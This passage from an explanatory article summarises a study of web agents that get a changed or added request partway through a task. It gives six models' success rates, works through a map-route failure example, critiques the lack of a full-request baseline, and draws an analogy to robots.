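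A language model wrote the opening requests and the later messages, and the researchers reviewed them. Each request and its later message had to mean the same as the original task when combined, and the later message had to be necessary for the right answer. The researchers let the agent work on the opening request alone, then replayed its actions up to the 60% point, inserted the message and let the agent continue from there.

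For comparison, they judged the first run, in which the agent never got the message, against the final request. This shows how often an agent would have been right without the update. When the message added a requirement, the results were:

| Model | Tasks solved with the update | Tasks solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 of 165 (55%) | 22 (13%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 (44%) | 22 (13%) |
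| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63 (38%) | 14 (8%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 49 (30%) | 19 (12%) |
| Qwen3 | 44 (27%) | 14 (8%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 (22%) | 14 (8%) |

The agents used the new information, and most successes came within about ten actions of the message. But the best model still failed on 45% of the tasks. All six models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

Zou and colleagues conclude that even capable agents often continue with outdated assumptions. They illustrate this with one case but don't count how many failures had this cause. An agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point to Randyland, in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so its answer described the wrong route. In the successful run, it updated the field and recalculated the route.

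The figures don't show how much harm the interruptions did, because no agent in the comparison had the complete request from the start and the models would probably have failed some of these tasks anyway. To separate the effect of the interruptions from the difficulty of the tasks, the researchers would have needed a third set of runs in which the agents received the full request at the beginning.

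A robot could make a mistake similar to the one in the failed map run, where the agent received the new starting point but left the old one in the form. The robot's language model might report that the blue table has moved while the motion controller keeps the old coordinates. The robot's software should therefore compare the controller's coordinates with the latest observation before it releases the stop, whatever the model has reported to the user.

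The web tasks were also easier than physical robot tasks in that the messages added information without undoing any of the agent's progress, and nobody could take an object the agent needed while it was deciding what to do.
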